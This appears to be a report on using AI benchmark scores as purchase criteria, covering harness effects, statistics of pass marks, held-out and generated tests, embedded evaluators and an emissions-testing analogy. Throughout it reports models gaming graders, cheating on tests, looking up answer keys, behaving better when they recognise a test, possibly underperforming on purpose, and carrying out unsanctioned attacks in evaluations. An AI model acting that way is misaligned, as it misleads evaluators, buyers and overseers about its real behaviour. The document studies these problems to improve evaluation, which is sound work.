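If a model's chance of success, *p*, is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, averaging the formula over *p* gives *k*/(*k* + 1). The model then scores 50% with one attempt, 67% with two and 75% with three. The gain from extra attempts depends on something picking out the successful one, which the grader can do on a benchmark. A company with a new bug may have no tests for it yet, so its programmers would have to check all three repairs themselves.

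### GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and goals by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026.

The scores come from two harnesses, both of which ARC Prize ran at six effort settings. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

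| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also come from different effort settings, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". At "max" in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. Raising effort from "low" to "max" adds 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly changes the score in the other. With a pass mark of 70%, Astra would fail at every effort setting in the Standard harness and pass at every setting in the other.

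OpenAI had argued for the more generous setup before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning and condensed old material instead of dropping it. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it says it uses the same settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's results for Astra support its claim that the settings matter.

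ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second result is more relevant to customers who will use those features.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

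### What a criterion has to specify

A requirement of "70% on this benchmark" is therefore incomplete. A fuller clause might require version 3.2 of a model, running on its developer's own service at high effort, to solve at least 70% of the items in version 2 of the benchmark. It would specify the harness and grader releases, allow a command line but no web access, and limit spending to $5 per item. The score would be the average of five runs, with one attempt per item in each. The evaluator would repeat any attempt that ended in a server error and count an item as failed if the model got the answer in a way the task did not permit.

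Such a clause makes the score reproducible, but the settings should also match the buyer's use. The parties should agree on the harness before testing starts, because a vendor who can adapt it may end up tuning it to the test items. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model carries this risk.

### Why a model may satisfy the grader without doing the task

In the stage of training called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards from a grader, which usually checks something simpler than the real goal. In the earlier example of the date library, code that gives the right answer only for the two dates in the tests would earn the same reward as a real repair. Rewarding such code makes similar shortcuts more likely, and the model may take them when an evaluator tests it, even if it has no intention to deceive.

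NIST notes that the problem is especially serious for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that can run programs and search the web has many more ways to reach a passing result. NIST distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information during the test that it would not have in real use, such as a later version of the software with the bug already fixed. This can happen even if the agent's training data contained no test items. In *grader gaming*, the agent's work scores well without accomplishing the task.

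NIST counts both as cheating even if the instructions do not forbid them, because either one can make the score a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended.

Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and gains there may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

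### What researchers could exploit and what models did

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that many agent benchmarks protect their graders poorly. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's agent exploited eight prominent benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

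*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated tool that found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks it covers, including one where an agent could pass by doing nothing.

A vendor could therefore cheat to get close to full marks on many of these tests. But the Berkeley agent was designed to find flaws, so its scores do not show that other models' published scores are false. Evaluators have to examine records of ordinary test runs to find out how often models cheat without being told to.

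NIST searched its records and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. OpenAI's o4-mini cheated on five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that fitted the tests but did not properly fix the bug, which added about 1 point to its score. OpenAI's o3 passed two by looking up a newer version of the software. NIST may have missed some cases, and these models are now old.

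*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers newer models in tests where they have to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat unprompted ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures are lower bounds, because AISI's automatic monitor may have missed cases, but they count attempts whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff also read the transcripts of its published evaluations, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results.

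It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend among the five models it tested. NIST cites a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally did cheat more, but the study deliberately used impossible tasks. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so the pass rate partly measures skill at finding loopholes.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

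Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's tests, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either. GPT-5.6 Sol's contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Evaluators have to examine what the model did, and they will find more cheating if they review carefully. NIST encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed their transcripts when they publish results.

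### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

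| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the huge interval. The highest estimate is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

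If a regulation required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold by the first method and above it by the other two. The right method depends on the purpose. A buyer should count cheating as failure, since it produces no usable work. For a safety threshold, counting cheating as failure may be too lenient, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

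METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different results even if they counted cheating the same way.

### A model that identified its test

BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes Anthropic's run of the benchmark with several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working together. Nobody had told the model that it was taking a test, but in two of the 1,266 tasks, after many failed searches, it suspected that the question came from a benchmark. It then worked out which one and obtained the protected answers.

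The model tried the same approach on 16 other tasks but did not get the answers. In four cases it focused so heavily on finding the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer. Anthropic did not consider this a safety failure, because it had not restricted how the model could search.

Anthropic reports in its system card for the model that an improved check flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

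### When a model can tell a test from ordinary use

The margins of error in earlier sections assume that a model treats a test item as it would treat the same request from a customer. If it can tell the two apart, that assumption may fail. Suppose a model lies in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real but only 1% of those it takes to be tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. An evaluator will measure a lying rate of

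0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the model recognizes that all its conversations with customers are real, customers will experience a rate of 10%. Testing 50,000 conversations instead of 500 would only give a more precise estimate of the 2.8%.

A model that recognises a test may look for the answer key or do worse on purpose, but recognising the test cannot give it a skill it lacks. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model might underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either because people instruct it to or by its own choice.

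There is fairly good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguish the two internally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the signals remained after the text was rewritten, which suggests that they don't simply reflect the unusual format of test questions. A model may still register the difference without acting on it.

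Anthropic found that its models changed their behaviour in some scenarios where they recognised a test. It acknowledged that its measures of test recognition are imperfect and may miss cases. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* relayed a similar report about OpenAI's models. These accounts are more credible because they cast doubt on the companies' own safety results, but they do not estimate how far off those results are in general.

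In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice put two Anthropic models in a situation that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one scenario, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It also does not show how often a model would recognize the test without being told.

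A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests may therefore mean either that the developer has made the model more trustworthy or that the model has become better at recognising tests. After its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will attack targets it does not have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. But in a different set of simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra may have recognised that OpenAI was testing it, or its training may have corrected the behaviour only in situations like the ones OpenAI tested. Either way, a buyer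 should not expect the 0% to hold in other settings.

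## Ways to keep a score informative once it is a criterion

Keeping test items secret stops a developer from memorising them, but it does not fix faulty items or help with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The other remedies are partial too, so a buyer with a lot at stake usually has to combine several.

### Held-out test sets

An evaluator can keep the items in a held-out set secret from everyone who builds models. As long as the items stay secret, developers cannot train on them, by accident or on purpose. Developers can still practise on similar questions, and they learn a little about the set from each score they receive. Methods such as the Ladder and the reusable holdout slow this leak.

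A secret test becomes less secret each time it is used. Most commercial models run on their developers' own computers, so an evaluator who tests one sends every question to the company with the most to gain from seeing it. The evaluator keeps the answers, but a developer with good staff could work them out. The evaluator can ask the developer not to store the questions, or run the model on neutral machines if the developer agrees. Replacing the questions after each test is safer but costs much more.

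The 2025 dispute over FrontierMath was about a developer's access to a supposedly private test. OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024, and it then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

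In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch replied that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher also denied that the company had used them to guide the development of o3. There is no public evidence to the contrary. But a verbal agreement is a weak basis for a release or purchase criterion, and a developer can benefit from test problems without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

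Epoch's main safeguard is the set of 50 problems for which OpenAI receives the questions but not the solutions. It was still finalising that set when it published its clarification, after the o3 record. Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate inflation. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the difference between its scores on 250 open problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of

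√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points. A developer could gain 10 points from its access, and the comparison would usually not be statistically significant.

The strongest objection to a secret test is that outsiders cannot check it. Epoch AI has made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public, and it found the errors it corrected in June 2026 through its own review. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so even someone with access would need a long time to check them all. An evaluator can partly answer the objection by letting independent experts inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement and by publishing the whole set once it is retired. Neither measure helps a vendor whose model has just failed because of a wrong answer key, so the contract should let the vendor appeal to someone who can see the items.

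### Dated and generated items

Another way to stop memorisation is to test a model on items that did not exist when its developer trained it. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training cutoff. The paper reports that this method revealed signs of contamination in some models and possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older benchmark.

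Dating a benchmark's problems does not stop a developer from training a model heavily on earlier contest problems, and the benchmark stays fresh only if someone keeps adding new ones. *USA* (September 2026), a paper on training language agents, used a release of LiveCodeBench with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The researchers followed common practice and used only the more recent problems, but even those predate a 2026 training cutoff. A contract should therefore require testing on problems published after the vendor delivered the model, rather than on a numbered release of the benchmark.

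Scores on fresh items are hard to compare over time. If one model scores 70% on the spring problems and another scores 66% on the autumn ones, the autumn problems may simply have been harder. The evaluator can check by running an unchanged reference model on both sets, preferably an open-weight model that no company can alter or withdraw. If the reference drops from 60% to 56%, the two new models probably perform about equally well. This correction adds noise. With 500 problems in each set, the adjusted difference has a standard error of about 4 points if the errors are independent, though it will be smaller in practice because the new model and the reference answer the same problems each season. The correction also assumes that harder problems lower every model's score by about the same amount. Comparability over time matters little to a buyer who only has to accept or reject one model today.

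If a computer can work out the correct answers, an evaluator can publish a program that generates test tasks before the vendor delivers a finished model. The two sides then draw a random number in public, which the program uses to generate several hundred tasks. Anyone can rerun the program with the same number and inspect every task, so this design avoids the objection to secret tests.

Consider the date library from the first section. A repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes the maintainers' two fixed tests. A generator could instead pick 500 random years between 2001 and 2400 and check whether the library accepts 29 February in each. The faulty rule is wrong for three of those 400 years (2100, 2200 and 2300), so the chance of catching it is

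1 − (397/400)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The vendor can also run the generator and train a model on a million of its tasks. That is harmless if the generator covers everything the buyer needs, but few do. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) applies generated items to programming, where running the code can show whether an answer is right, but no program can reliably judge whether a reply to an angry customer is good.

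### A purchase test on the buyer's own records

A buyer's own unpublished test cases protect against contamination and resemble the work the model will do. US agencies can already run such tests under M-25-22. The main burdens are staff time and the careful handling of confidential records.

Suppose a company wants a system to read suppliers' invoices and enter the amount, due date and account number in its books. After the vendor delivers the system, the company draws 300 invoices at random from those that arrived in the past month. Two employees record the correct entries without seeing the system's output. The system fails on an invoice if it gets any entry wrong, and the company accepts the system if it fails on at most 8 invoices.

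If the system truly fails on a share *p* of invoices and the draws are independent, the chance of acceptance is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 8, of

C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*),

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* invoices out of 300. A system that fails 5% of the time will fail on 15 of the 300 on average, and one that fails 2% of the time will fail on 6.

| True failure rate | Accepted with one attempt | Accepted with up to two attempts |
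|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 84.9% | 97.7% |
| 3% | 45.4% | 70.1% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 6.7% |

The limit of 8 comes from the 5% row. If the company allowed 9 failures, a system with a 5% failure rate would pass 6.5% of the time, so 8 is the highest limit that keeps this risk below one in twenty. But the test also rejects about 15% of systems that fail only 2% of the time.

A second attempt on 300 new invoices nearly doubles the poor system's chance of acceptance, from 3.4% to 6.7%, and cuts the good system's chance of rejection from 15.1% to 2.3%. The company can get most of that benefit without the extra risk by allowing two attempts but only 7 failures in each. It would then accept the poor system 3.2% of the time and the good one 93.5% of the time, better on both counts than a single attempt with a limit of 8. It would need another 300 invoices whenever a system fails the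 first attempt, which happens to the good system in about a quarter of cases.

The number of attempts still needs a cap. With ten attempts at the original limit of 8, the poor system would pass at least once 29% of the time. If ten vendors each submit a system that fails 5% of the time and each gets one attempt, the chance that at least one of them passes is also 29%.

The second attempt also has to use new invoices. If the company showed the vendor the system's 15 failures and then repeated the test on the same 300 invoices, the vendor could pass by fixing seven of those failures individually, which would hardly change the system's failure rate on next month's invoices.

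If each employee needs ten minutes per invoice, checking one sample takes 100 hours. The company can use the same answers for every bidder if it tests all the bidders before revealing any results. It should also repeat a smaller version of the test after the purchase, because the vendor may update the model and suppliers may change their invoices.

Small suppliers may find tests like this harder to afford than large ones, because connecting a product to a buyer's test system takes about the same work whatever the supplier's size. AI CERTs' *Government AI Procurement Frameworks Reshape Federal Buying* predicts that smaller firms will struggle with the documentation and testing that US agencies now ask for, though AI CERTs sells certifications and offers no data to support this. Buyers can reduce the burden by running and paying for the test themselves, and several towns or hospitals with similar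 needs could share one. Public leaderboards are not obviously fairer, since a large developer can afford to test dozens of variants on them. A small supplier with a good product and no ranking may do better in a test on real invoices.

### Limits on attempts and publication of every result

An evaluator can limit attempts only if developers cannot run the test themselves. If the test set is public, a developer can try a thousand versions privately and submit the best one as its first attempt. The evaluator can count attempts if it uses hidden or fresh items, because it then runs every test itself.

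Permanently publishing every result addresses selective reporting, because readers can see how many variants a developer tried and discount the best score accordingly. Singh and colleagues proposed this for Chatbot Arena, which has not adopted it. A developer could still practise on similar tests or enter variants through another company. It might also stop submitting experimental versions if every poor result stays on record, so the evaluator would learn about problems later. Publishing the results when the model is released, rather than immediately, would make developers less likely to withhold those versions.

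### Audit trails and expiry dates

Even results reported honestly and in full mislead if the benchmark's items are faulty. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

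Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. A buyer can learn very little from that score because OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had built and checked the tasks.

With an audit trail, companies with SWE-bench clauses in their contracts could have agreed to count only the sound tasks. An audit trail does not prevent contamination or tuning, and its value depends on who carries out the audit. Auditing also takes a lot of work. At the rate of OpenAI's February audit, covering all 500 tasks would take at least 3,000 reviews.

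An audit trail describes a benchmark as it was on the day of the audit, so a contract's score requirement also needs an expiry date. The parties might agree that the requirement lapses after a year unless they renew it, or sooner if the maintainers withdraw the benchmark. The second condition matters because a benchmark can lose support within a year, as when OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after only five months. An expiry date does leave the vendor less certain about what it must deliver, and both sides have to negotiate more often.

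A benchmark can also retire individual problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch removes each problem once a person or an AI solves it, so no model can earn credit for an already published solution. But because the collection keeps changing and some of its problems may have no solution, Epoch does not report a percentage for each model, and nobody could use the collection to set a pass mark.

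### Independent evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see only a model's answers, so they cannot search its training data for test items, count the versions its developer tried, or read results the developer did not publish. An evaluator with access to the developer's internal systems could do all three.

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Both promises concern safety rather than benchmark scores, but they are the largest trial so far of this kind of checking.

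Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

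Redactions can still remove a lot. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe which evidence was missing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He also described the review as separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. His reason may be a good one, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the analysis, just as they have to trust reported scores on a secret test set.

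OpenAI began more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to training and evaluation data, source code and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each project needs. The project closest to the subject of test scores, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and the exploitation of graders, but none of the four projects checks the scores OpenAI advertises.

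In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

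Evaluators may also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even a fully independent evaluator is limited by the tests. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative about settings beyond those tested.

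### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, developers cannot set all the terms of evaluation themselves, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and appoint independent experts to do it (European Commission, *Article 92*). Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

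*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand a model's parameters and source code, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which directly addresses the problem of secret questions passing through a vendor's computers. When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

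These powers let the Commission investigate particular models. The regulation does not require every model to pass an examination, and it sets no minimum score. How much the Commission learns from an evaluation will still depend on which tasks its experts choose and how they grade them.

### What happened with vehicle emissions

Car makers have faced a similar criterion for decades. To sell a car in Europe, a manufacturer had to show that the car met emission limits in a laboratory test, in which a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds while the car ran on rollers. Engineers knew the schedule to the second, much as AI developers know the items in a public test set.

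The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that new European cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. The average official figure fell 30% over that period, from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adjusted for the gap, emissions fell only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams. Much of the gap did not require manufacturers to break the law. They could choose favourable tyres and fully charge the battery before the test, and some fuel-saving technology worked better in the test than in traffic.

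Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two models with a portable analyser on board and measured nitrogen oxide emissions many times the US limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a defeat device. This was software that recognised the official test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the emission controls fully only then, so running the laboratory test more often would not have exposed the problem. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

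From September 2017, Europe also required new car types to pass a test on public roads, which at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The ICCT had found in 2014 that early Euro 6 diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the limit on the road. Later measurements found that diesel cars approved under the road test emitted far less. For carbon dioxide, Europe only replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, and the gap between official and on-road emissions narrowed but did not close. Using data from the fuel meters of cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about three and a half times their official figures.

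The contrast suggests that road testing helped, but this was not a controlled experiment. After the scandal, manufacturers also faced fines, lawsuits and city bans on older diesels, any of which could have encouraged cleaner engines. The road test also covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so engineers can still concentrate on those conditions.

Measurement is harder for an AI buyer than for a car regulator. An analyser measures the gas the regulator wants to reduce, but someone has to judge the quality of a bug repair or a letter to a customer. Roads are also fairly similar for most drivers, so one road test works for a whole continent, while a law firm and a software company need different tests of the same model. And a vendor can replace a hosted model overnight under the same name, so a single approval is less durable than it is for a car.

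The comparison with Volkswagen's defeat device is also imperfect. Its engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could look for the code and for the people who ordered it. A language model may learn to recognise tests through ordinary training, without any engineer intending it, and there may be no separate code to find.
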